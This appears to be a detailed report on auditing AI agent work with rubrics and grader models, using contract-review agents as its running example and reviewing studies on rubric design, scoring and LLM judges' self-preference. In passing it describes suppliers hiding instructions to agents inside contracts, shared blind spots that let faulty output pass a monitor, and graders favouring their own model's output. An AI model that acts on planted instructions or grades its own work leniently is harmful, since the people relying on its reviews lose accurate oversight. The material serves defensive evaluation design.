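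One way to learn something with less work is to give the 12 false passes to a grader from another vendor. If the new grader is as accurate as the first and its misses are independent of the first grader's, it should catch about 10 of them. Another grader of the same kind as the first would catch about 5. If the new grader also catches only about 5, the faults are probably hard for models in general to detect, and changing vendors won't help much.

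### Testing the weakest-link rule

Ghanem and Al-Bander work through the case of an agent that matches invoices with orders and delivery receipts. In their example, an internal audit of this agent with grades of (1, 0, 1), the same as the internal audit team's grader in the contract case, finds and reports 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see. They calculated this figure from values they chose rather than measuring it.

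They assume that each reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults and that 90 per cent of those misses have a shared cause, which makes *g* 0.09. A second reviewer would then catch only 9.9 per cent of the faults that the agent missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it catches, so it would report 5.9 per cent of the faults that the agent missed. Other plausible values for the shared causes and the reporting give results from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The calculation leaves out anything the human auditors would find by themselves.

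The contract company has better evidence. Its experts measured the 80 per cent figure, so it already reflects the blind spots the grader shares with the agents, except any the experts also share.

The model is more useful for testing the weakest-link rule. For each of the 64 possible combinations of grades, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the audit's detection rate for the kind of fault, out of four, that it detected least often. When two combinations had different overall grades, the one with the higher grade had the higher detection rate in 70.5 per cent of cases and the lower rate in 5.4 per cent. The rest were ties, nearly all between combinations with detection rates of zero. The rule overstated an audit's protection, as calculated by the model, in 27 per cent of combinations, compared with 92 per cent for averaging the three grades.

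This is a good argument against averaging, but not a decisive one for taking the lowest grade. Multiplying the three grades overstates protection even less often, in 16 per cent of combinations, but understates it more often. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade partly because it is easy to read and shows which part of the audit is weakest.

Audits with the same overall grade can also perform very differently. Those graded 1 detect between 0 and 51.6 per cent of the faults they handle worst. The best of them, an in-house audit with well-separated components and strong evidence (1, 3, 3), detects more than the outside firm's audit (2, 2, 2), which has a higher overall grade but reaches only 45.8 per cent. This ranking is uncertain because it depends on how much a panel of models from several vendors helps. Under a more cautious assumption about the panel, the in-house audit falls to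 30.6 per cent and the outside firm's does better.

The fault a system handles worst matters most when someone can choose the fault, as a supplier can by hiding instructions to the agents in a contract. A low evidence grade matters less to a company that worries mainly about honest mistakes and trusts its AI department not to rewrite logs. Such a company should therefore check all three grades for the weakness that matters for its own risks.

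### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on control comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict on paper, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

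Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in two regions and changed the audit rules for a random half of them over two years. For that half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

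Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59 per cent of back-check readings exceeded it. About 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by about 80 per cent.

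The reform did not end false reporting. In the reformed group, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, against 14 per cent in the back-checks. But audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported violations more often under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed factories when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and go on as before. Even with back-checks, they would still have a reason to seem lenient if they were not randomly assigned.

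The people who choose a grading model, write its instructions and set its pass mark may have a stake in its grades, even though its fee does not motivate the model itself. If the AI department picks the contract grader, it can try five models and keep the one that passes the most recommendations. That choice can bias the grades even if none of the models is dishonest. The purchasing department should therefore choose the grader, pay for it regardless of the grades, and have experts recheck a random sample that neither the AI department nor the grader's supplier knows in advance.

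Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the reformed factories, mainly among the heaviest polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. An independent grader cannot change the contract agents' behavior in this way because they never learn their grades.

### What older standards require

Engineers who verify critical software have long distinguished technical, managerial and financial independence. NASA lists these three as the key parameters of independence in its software handbook, and they also appear in IEEE 1012, a software verification standard (IEEE, 2005).

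Technical independence means that the verifiers did not develop the software and form their own understanding of the problem, preferably with their own tools. Managerial independence gives a separate organisation responsibility for the verification, including the choice of what to test. Financial independence puts the budget outside the developers' control. This matters because tight deadlines and limited money can push managers to cut back verification just when the risk of errors makes more of it necessary, according to a 1993 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

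Managerial and financial independence together correspond roughly to Ghanem and Al-Bander's control scale, and technical independence to their components scale. Under IEEE 1012, the two sides may also share tools that would cost too much to duplicate, but the verifiers should first test whether the tools could hide errors. The contract company could test its document software by running it on contracts whose annexes contain known faults. The three parts of independence do not directly address whether someone could have altered the evidence.

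The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is less strict. Its provision MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. The internal audit team's grader could meet that provision even though it uses the same model family as the agents. The framework is voluntary, and NIST's *Measure*, the part of its companion guide that covers this provision, includes a notice that the framework is being revised.

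### Reviewers inside the team

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent team with enough reviewers would check itself, by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep costs below a limit that made this impossible, so they had to choose which goal to favour.

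Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, and each programmer built one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of all five models, so a model's results on one task didn't reliably predict its results on the other.

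The researchers tried separate reviewers for each programmer, programmers who reviewed each other, and reviews by the project manager. They also told reviewers in each arrangement to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these measures reliably closed the gap.

Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, found fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix those they found. They tended to stay within their assigned part, which is sensible for each agent but can leave nobody responsible for the whole. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16 per cent on the news task, where the result could have been due to chance. All the models came from Anthropic. The analysis also left out the teams with reviewers, so it offers a plausible but untested explanation of why review failed.

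The most helpful change was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements first. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 points over an ordinary team. The safety lead ran on the same model and belonged to the same team, so as an auditor it would score 0 for both control and components. It still improved the work, which the researchers could tell because they scored every program on patient records the agents had not seen.

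Graders outside the system also need clear responsibilities. Suppose the contract company has one grader check liability terms and another check prices. If a clause lowers the supplier's liability whenever the price falls, each grader may leave it to the other to notice. One grader should be explicitly responsible for judging the whole recommendation.

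## Writing the rubric

Even a grader that shares nothing with the agents will miss a fault that its rubric doesn't cover. The contract company therefore starts by asking the manager and the contract experts what would make the manager reject a recommendation. They might list advice to sign a contract that the purchasing rules forbid, an overlooked liability or a misquoted clause. Each of these reasons can become a criterion, but layout doesn't need one if nobody would reject a recommendation over it.

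What counts as a reason depends on who will use the solution. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can turn business problems into mathematical models. One of its tasks is to divide 12 people into project teams. An agent that tries every possible division can find the best one, but it gets at most 2 points out of 5 for its model because the critical criteria require a particular method. That is reasonable in a test of mathematical skill, but a manager who only needed the teams would have nothing to complain about. The contract rubric should likewise judge the information the recommendation gives the manager, not how the agents arrived at the recommendation.

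### Why graders credit unmet criteria

In the training experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, graders often credited criteria that the answers did not meet. The team collected 53,447 of these errors, had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each, and grouped the causes into three types. The contract examples below are invented. The rules are inferences, since the team did not test rewritten criteria.

| What the grader does | Share of wrong credits | Contract example | Rule for the writer |
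|---|---|---|---|
| Credits a compound criterion that is only partly met | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the liability limit and the rule it breaks, but the recommendation gives only the limit | Make each part a separate criterion |
| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | The recommendation says that clause 14 "deserves attention", and the grader infers the rest | Require a quotation that meets the criterion |
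| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The recommendation discusses the supplier's insurance, and the grader counts this as liability | State the exact claim and list near misses that don't count |

Most of the errors with compound criteria, 32.9 of the 36.0 points, came from criteria that required two things when the answer contained only one. The graders already had instructions to credit a criterion only if every part was met, so a general warning evidently isn't enough. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the kinds of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions. A company that buys a better grader will therefore have fewer wrong credits, but probably of the same kinds.

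Splitting a criterion is a problem if its parts are only useful together, because a solution can then earn points for meeting only some of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a remedy for training rewards that also works here, which is to group such criteria and give credit only if all of them hold. The grader still judges each criterion separately, and the scoring formula combines the results.

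The rubric's writer should also specify where the evidence for each criterion is. Fu and colleagues specify for every checkpoint whether the grader should look at the written answer, the code or the result of running it. For liability, the contract grader needs the whole contract, including its annexes, and the relevant purchasing rule.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a grading toolkit that allows the verdict "cannot assess" when evidence is missing. The rubric's owner decides in advance whether the software then skips the criterion, gives it partial credit or counts it as failed. If an annex is missing and the software skips the liability criterion, a recommendation that meets all the other criteria still scores 100 per cent. If the missing annex affects a critical criterion, the company should withhold the pass until someone finds it.

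Rao and Callison-Burch also compared yes-or-no criteria with graded ones on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. On factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, their grader matched the reference answer 87 per cent of the time. On four graded criteria, it chose exactly the right level only 38 to 58 per cent of the time, but was within one level in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. Because only one criterion was yes-or-no, its subject matter could explain the difference, rather than the type of scale. Yes-or-no criteria suit the contracts in any case, because the purchasing rules set definite limits.

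### What a solution should not contain

Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead, ramble or get things wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria rewarding an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight in their rubrics, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent.

This imbalance may explain why the panel of three leading models reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric. The panel compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it had the rubric, but the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its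 answers had grown longer and contained more false claims.

The judgments without a rubric also came from models, which may have preferences of their own. The study does not prove that missing penalties caused the decline. The same trained model kept improving on HealthBench, a benchmark written by doctors. But criteria that reward content carry 76.1 per cent of the weight on HealthBench too, so it may have failed to detect some of the same faults.

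An independent grader doesn't train the contract agents, but the agents' developer may have trained the underlying model on similar rubrics. Such a model could tend to list every conceivable risk. For each criterion that rewards content, the company should therefore identify the easiest way to satisfy it and add a criterion that penalises that shortcut.

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) give harms much more attention. They test AI assistants on everyday tasks, and 381 of their 721 criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of an email. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every criterion for correct work, 4,560 (11 per cent) failed at least one safety criterion. A rubric that covered only correctness would have passed these attempts. Some of the failures were probably false alarms, because human annotators upheld only 10 of the 17 safety failures they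 checked.

Simple code should check whatever it can. In the chatbot test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the grader recognised 70 per cent of the replies that were too short but only 14 per cent of those that were too long. A company that wants short recommendations should set a word limit and have a program count the words.

### Six criteria for the contract agents

The running example starts with a single critical criterion, which requires the recommendation to name every term that breaks the purchasing rules. This is too broad, because the manager could accept a missed price term but not a missed liability. The company therefore splits the criterion and adds four others.

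| Criterion | What the grader compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Liability: the recommendation names every liability term that breaks the purchasing rules | Contract and annexes with the liability rules | 5, critical |
| Advice: it tells the manager to sign, renegotiate or refuse, as the purchasing rules require | Contract with all the rules | 5, critical |
| Price: it names every price term that breaks the purchasing rules | Price clauses with the price rules | 3 |
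| Accuracy: it says nothing about the contract that the contract contradicts | Each statement with the clause it describes | 3 |
| Exit: it gives the last date on which the company can give notice | Stated date with the termination clause | 2 |
| Restraint: it objects to no term that the purchasing rules allow | Each objection with the rules | 2 |

For the liability, price and exit criteria, the grader must quote the sentence in the recommendation that meets the criterion. The liability criterion also has a note that a remark about insurance does not count. The accuracy and restraint criteria penalise harms and make up a quarter of the total weight. Restraint also rules out the easiest way to meet the liability and price criteria, which is to object to every clause in the contract.

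Giving points for avoiding harm has an odd side effect. A blank page contains no false statements and no needless objections, so it scores 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit can avoid this by giving harms negative weights:

score = (weights of content criteria met − weights of harms found) ÷ total weight of content criteria

A blank page now scores zero, as does any solution that would otherwise score below zero. The company can keep the simpler version because a blank page fails both critical criteria anyway.

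### How one missed liability can still score 75 per cent

Suppose the agents review a contract for hiring forklifts. One clause makes the company liable without limit for damage to the forklifts, which the purchasing rules forbid. Another raises the price by more than the rules allow. The recommendation advises the manager to renegotiate because of the price rise and never mentions the uncapped liability. It meets the other five criteria, and "renegotiate" happens to be the right advice. Its score is

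weighted score = weights of criteria met ÷ total weight = (5 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2) ÷ 20 = 75%

If the pass mark is 70 per cent, the recommendation passes. The manager negotiates a better price and signs a contract with unlimited liability.

The next table compares several recommendations for this contract. With critical-criterion scoring, a recommendation passes only if it meets both critical criteria and scores at least 70 per cent overall.

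| Recommendation | Equal weights | Chosen weights | All-or-nothing | Critical-criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the uncapped liability | 83%, pass | 75%, pass | fail | fail |
| Misses the price rise and the notice date | 67%, fail | 75%, pass | fail | pass |
| Misses only the notice date | 83%, pass | 90%, pass | fail | pass |
| Blank page | 33%, fail | 25%, fail | fail | fail |

Equal weights give the worst result, because the dangerous recommendation passes and one with two lesser omissions fails. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

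However, better weights alone may not help much. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the criteria and the verdicts on them fixed and changed only how the scores were weighted and combined. None of the alternatives consistently improved the results. In the forklift case, the chosen weights lower the score from 83 to 75 per cent, but the dangerous recommendation still passes.

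Raising the pass mark to 80 per cent would fail the recommendation that misses the liability, but it would also fail the one that misses the price rise and the notice date, since both score 75. Any pass mark above 75 per cent would catch the missed liability here, so Ding (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *ADARUBRIC*, that no pass mark on a weighted total can stop good marks elsewhere from hiding one serious failure. But with these weights, no pass mark lets a company reject a missed liability and still accept the two lesser omissions.

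Ding's remedy is a minimum score for each quality as well as for the total. On a set of web tasks, removing these minimums slightly lowered the grader's correlation with human rankings, from 0.79 to 0.75. A critical criterion does the same job when the verdict is yes or no. Fu and colleagues use a milder version, in which failing a critical checkpoint limits the score for that part of the work. They also write at least one critical checkpoint for each trap they build into a task. The contract company could write one for liability terms that suppliers tend to put in annexes.

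All-or-nothing scoring is the strictest of the methods. In one *ShellBench* task, an assistant has to choose a restaurant that suits everyone and name the files that support its choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed all nine checks. Another 518 failed only because they did not name the required files. The user had asked for those names, so the failures are real. But the pass rate of 26 per cent would mislead someone who mainly wanted a place to eat.

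All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the effect of the grader's errors. Suppose the grader should pass at least 90 per cent of the recommendations that meet all six criteria, and its errors on different criteria are independent. With all-or-nothing scoring, it can wrongly mark each criterion as failed at most 1.7 per cent of the time. If only two criteria are critical, the limit rises to about 5 per cent, because errors on the others rarely add up to a fail. The company should therefore reserve the critical label for faults that would each justify rejecting a recommendation. It should also give the manager the verdict on every criterion, because two recommendations that both score 75 per cent can have very different faults.

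### What the rubric adds to the grader

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much graders depend on the parts of a rubric by removing them. Two fairly cheap models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded all the answers. On 12 of the questions, they graded with the full rubric, then with the official answer but no criteria, and finally with neither. Lin measured reliability as the share of score variation that reflects differences between answers rather than between graders.

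| What the graders had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference as long as the graders had the official answer. With neither, they disagreed more and gave scores higher by about 7 per cent of full marks.

A new supplier contract, however, has no official answer. An expert would have to review the contract to write one, and then the manager would hardly need the agents. Lin's results for individual questions are more useful here. Without the official answer, the graders could still distinguish between answers to a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread between answers shrank to about a third.

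The liability criterion is like the questions that graders could work out, because a grader can find the clause and compare it with the limit in the purchasing rules. It is harder to judge whether a price is good for the current market, unless the rubric supplies a reference price. The figures and rules that the contract rubric refers to may therefore be its most valuable part.

Lin's title overstates the result. No human marked the answers, so the graders could have agreed with one another and still been wrong. The essays also received nearly identical scores however much guidance the graders had, even on a 26-level scale, so either the essays were equally good or the graders could not tell them apart.

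*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, by Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND (2026), compared ways of giving a grader the same rubric. Five models graded student essays, replies to harmful requests, answers about biology and records of agents ordering DNA. The simplest method put the expert-written rubric into one prompt. In the other methods, a model rewrote the rubric, the grader worked through it in parts, or software tuned the prompt. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the human graders' scores, as a percentage of the scoring scale.

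| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Rubric divided into parts | 13.6 | 23.5 | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Prompt tuned by software | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The simplest method was the best or close to the best in every case. For harmful requests, all five models had errors of 44 to 52 per cent with the rewritten rubric, which suggests that the rewriting had damaged the rubric itself. In a small pilot, GPT-4.1 with the expert rubric came closer to the experts' essay scores than three non-experts did, and cost less than a thousandth as much.

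The comparison favours the original rubrics, though, because the experts had used them to produce the reference scores, at least for the essays and the biology answers. Each biology question came with its own list of points, and going through the list one item at a time seemed to help the weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3 to 15.5 per cent. All the models are old, and none was a reasoning model. The RAND results are a good argument against elaborating a rubric that experts already use successfully, but they don't show that a new rubric should combine several requirements in one criterion.

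*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a more elaborate method called RULERS. A model first turns the human rubric into a checklist, which stays the same for every text. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence. Software checks that evidence against the text where it can. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the results into a score.

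On student essays graded by GPT-4o-mini, agreement with human scores rose from 0.46 with direct scoring to 0.71 with RULERS, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Adjusting the direct scores with the same kind of fitted formula raised agreement to 0.54, so the checklist and evidence seem to account for the rest of the gain. On summaries, RULERS was only slightly better than adjusted direct scoring, at 0.40 against 0.37, and with only 100 human-scored examples direct scoring was ahead. Removing the fixed checklist, the evidence or the final adjustment to the human scale lowered agreement on all four sets of texts, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

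One likely reason dividing a rubric helped here but not at RAND is the source of the examples. Dev and colleagues set the weights of their sub-criteria using 85 examples written by a model, while Hong and colleagues used scores from people. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, a contract company that wants to fit its weights to data needs recommendations that experts have assessed. It should not use the 200 recommendations in its calibration set both to fit the weights and to measure the grader's errors.

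Rubrics also help less with criteria that call for judgement. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade research reports against 931 expert-written criteria. The models disagreed on 27.9 per cent of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15 per cent of those about depth or listing items. This gives rubric writers another reason to favour lists of content, even when the manager cares more about the analysis.

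### Experts, models and a trial run

A rubric written by a model can improve on a generic one. On Ding's web tasks, scores from a fixed rubric for qualities such as helpfulness and fluency correlated at 0.51 with human rankings. The correlation rose to 0.65 with a template for the field and to 0.72 with a rubric that a model wrote for the type of task. But the RAND tests give little reason to have a model rewrite a rubric that experts have already written.

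The contract experts should therefore supply the reasons for rejection and the limits that decide them. A model can then look for compound criteria, suggest near misses and point out unclear wording, but an expert should approve every change. This should be a different model from the one that runs the agents, because a model that tends to omit annexes may leave them out of both the recommendation and the rubric. This would be a shared miss, a fault that the system and the grader both overlook for the same reason.

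Before using the rubric, the company should try it on real work. For example, it could take 30 old recommendations from outside the calibration set and have two experts apply the rubric to them separately. The manager would then decide whether to accept each recommendation without looking at the rubric.

- If the experts disagree on a criterion, its wording is probably unclear.
- If the rubric passes a recommendation that the manager rejects, a criterion may be missing or may need to be critical.
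- If the rubric fails a recommendation that the manager accepts, a criterion may be unnecessary or too strict.

The trial should also include a blank page and an expert-written recommendation. Lin ran a similar check, in which blank answer sheets scored zero in all 432 gradings and the official answers averaged 99 per cent. If the expert's recommendation scores badly, the company should check the rubric before blaming the expert. After the trial, the rubric's wording should stay fixed for the whole batch so that every recommendation is graded on the same criteria.

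### Faults that nobody wrote down

Locking the rubric's wording also locks in any gaps. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method preserves the flaws of a vague or incomplete rubric, and Rao and Callison-Burch say that checking whether criteria measure what they should is an open problem. The six contract criteria, for example, don't cover a supplier close to bankruptcy or a new law that makes a clause unenforceable. A recommendation could meet all six and still lead the manager into a bad contract.

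The running example offers a way to look for such gaps, provided the experts judged the 200 recommendations by their own standards and not by the rubric. An expert can apply the rubric to the 12 recommendations that the grader passed but the experts found unacceptable. If a recommendation fails, the grader misapplied a criterion. If it passes, the rubric is missing something, and even a grader that applied it perfectly would have passed the recommendation.

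The company can also ask the grader whether it sees any other reason to reject the recommendation. The answer should go to the manager as a comment and not affect the score, because such an open question is likely to produce inconsistent verdicts. Experts should still read a random sample of passing recommendations without the rubric, since the grader may also miss faults that the rubric doesn't cover. If they find no such fault in a sample of 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. If they find one, the company can add a criterion for the next batch.

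## Choosing who grades: people, another model or a panel

A finished rubric still needs a grader to apply it. The contract company could ask one of its contract experts or train junior staff to work through the criteria. It could also use the agents' own model in a fresh session, with no memory of the work, or a model from another family (another developer's line of models). Or it could combine several graders.

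| Grader | Cost and speed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Contract expert | Highest cost; hours or days | Lapses of attention, personal standards |
| Trained non-expert | Lower pay, but at least as much reading time | Missing faults that take legal or commercial knowledge to notice |
| Agents' own model, fresh session | Cents; minutes | Repeating the agents' misreadings, leniency towards familiar text |
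| Model from another family | Cents; minutes | Many of the same misreadings, its own leniency or harshness |
| Panel of models | Cents per member; minutes | Missing faults that most members miss together |
| Expert and model, with a moderator | One expert reading per case, plus the disputed cases | Missing faults that the expert and the model both overlook |

Models are much cheaper graders than people. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, spent $77.81 on two models that scored 2,000 answers to general questions, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. That is about 4 cents an answer, compared with $2.50 to $3.75. Grading a long contract would cost more with either, but a model would still finish within minutes, while an expert might need an hour and have other work to do first.

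Experts are the usual standard for judging other graders, but they also disagree. In Estonia's upper secondary leaving exam, two experts mark each essay without seeing each other's marks, and a third reads it if the marks differ by more than 30 per cent. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.5 per cent of essays needed a third reading in 2023 and 8.5 per cent in 2024. More than half of the students who appealed in those years got a higher mark.

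There is less evidence on trained non-experts, and it is not encouraging. In RAND's small pilot, three of them matched the experts' essay scores less closely than GPT-4.1 did. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), three researchers with graduate training in language technology compared 400 pairs of chatbot answers. The team excluded one of them under quality rules it had set in advance, and the other two agreed on only 266 pairs. But choosing the better of two chatbot answers is a matter of taste, and a non-expert should do better at checking whether a recommendation gives the right notice date.

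### Do models favour their own work?

The agents' own model is the easiest grader to set up. The main objection is self-preference, a model's tendency to grade its own or its family's output more favourably than other graders do. A fresh session doesn't remove this tendency. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports experiments in which twelve models from five families answered the same tasks and then graded all the answers against yes-or-no criteria. The graders saw the task, the answer and the criterion, but were not told which model had written the answer.

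In two of the three sets of tasks, a program could check every criterion. One set had writing instructions, such as a ban on commas, and the other had tests that a piece of code must pass. The team could therefore count how often a grader passed a criterion that the answer had in fact failed:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the grader passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

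A grader that is equally lenient towards its own answers and those of others has a ratio of 1. On the writing instructions, eleven of the twelve graders had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On code, six graders were over 50 per cent more likely to pass a failed criterion when the answer was their own. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but 97 per cent of its verdicts were right, so that figure is based on few errors.

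"Preference" may be the wrong word for some of this, because a model that misunderstands a task will write faulty code and then, for the same reason, find nothing wrong with it. Pombal and colleagues tested whether the result could be explained by some code being hard to judge, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four bands of difficulty. But they measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all twelve graders, which doesn't show how hard it is for a model to see its own faults. The cause matters little to the contract company. If the agents' own model were 50 per cent more likely than the current grader to pass their faulty work, the 12 false passes would become 18.

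The third set of tasks was HealthBench, where no program can check the criteria. The team used the majority verdict of five large models, each from a different family, as the reference. After an adjustment for general leniency, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6. However, five of the twelve models underrated their own answers, and the average over all twelve was only 1.4 points in their own favour. A company therefore has to measure self-preference in the model it plans to use. Criteria that penalise harmful content were more prone to self-preference than criteria that reward good content, so the accuracy and restraint criteria in the contract rubric deserve the closest check.

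Choosing a more capable model doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues compared 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and found that the more capable ones were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Asking for separate verdicts on qualities such as accuracy and clarity, instead of one overall verdict, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5 per cent.

Larger effects appear when models rank answers side by side. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed that same answer. All eight models favoured their own answers, by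 between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). The quality of the answers cannot explain the gap, because each comparison is between rankings of the same answer. However, the models' rankings can be compared only with each other, because the doctors' own review is incomplete.

Hiding the author's name did not reduce the preference. On a sample of 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with the names shown.

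The models also scored each answer from 0 to 5, which is closer to the contract grader's task of assessing one recommendation at a time. Four of the eight models clearly overrated their own answers, by 0.32 to 0.67 points. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other models did but scored them 0.75 points lower, possibly because it scores harshly in general.

Using a different model from the same family carries a similar risk. Awuni and colleagues tested four older families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) in 9,312 comparisons of two answers, in which no model judged its own output. Each family's answers received more support from that family's grader than from the other three. The difference was 3.4 percentage points for Llama and up to 8.4 for Gemma.

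Simply comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading. That calculation made Qwen look strongly biased mainly because Qwen's answers were better, and it made Yi look almost unbiased because Yi's answers were worse.

### Why one study found no family bias

Lin found no such preference in the exam study, where the rubric included the official answer for 16 of the 24 questions. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave the other's answers nearly the same average mark as its own, with a difference of at most 1.2 per cent of full marks.

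The official answers are one likely reason. The coding criteria in the study by Pombal and colleagues were just as definite, but the grader had to work out for itself whether the code would pass, so any misunderstanding could carry over into the verdict. A grader with an official answer only has to compare the solution with it. The rubric in the medical study listed five broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, but no answers. When Ansari and colleagues removed it for 100 questions, the preference was 1.26 places, about the same as before. A rubric probably limits self-preference only as far as it gives the grader something to compare the answer with. This is an inference, because Lin measured family preference only with the rubric in place.

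The choice of models may also matter. Claude Sonnet 5 was also in the medical study, where it scored its own answers slightly lower than the other models scored them. GPT-5.6 Luna was not in that study, but the related models Sol and Terra had the two strongest preferences in the rankings. Two models and 24 questions are too few to show that a good rubric removes the bias in general.

Writing style is another possible explanation. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a grader's own model family was about twice as predictable to that grader, word by word, as text from other families. When they allowed for predictability, the estimated family effect shrank by 61 per cent. This is only an association, since predictable text may also be better in ways a grader should reward.

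Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, then graded all the selections without knowing who had made them. Each model had recognisable selection habits, but the selections contained none of its own prose. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, the eight graders that used the scale properly showed no significant preference for their own work. An analysis of all ten that let the effect vary by grader gave the same result.

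This suggests that much of the apparent self-preference is a response to familiar wording or to a real difference in quality. But story elements can't be factually wrong, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

In a second experiment, the same team told graders either that a selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", whether or not this was true. Graders gave scores 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when told the selection was their own. Names had the opposite effect in the medical study, perhaps because a model can't tell from a label such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" that the text is its own. The contract grader's instructions should therefore not mention authorship, although most of the problem remains even when authorship is hidden.

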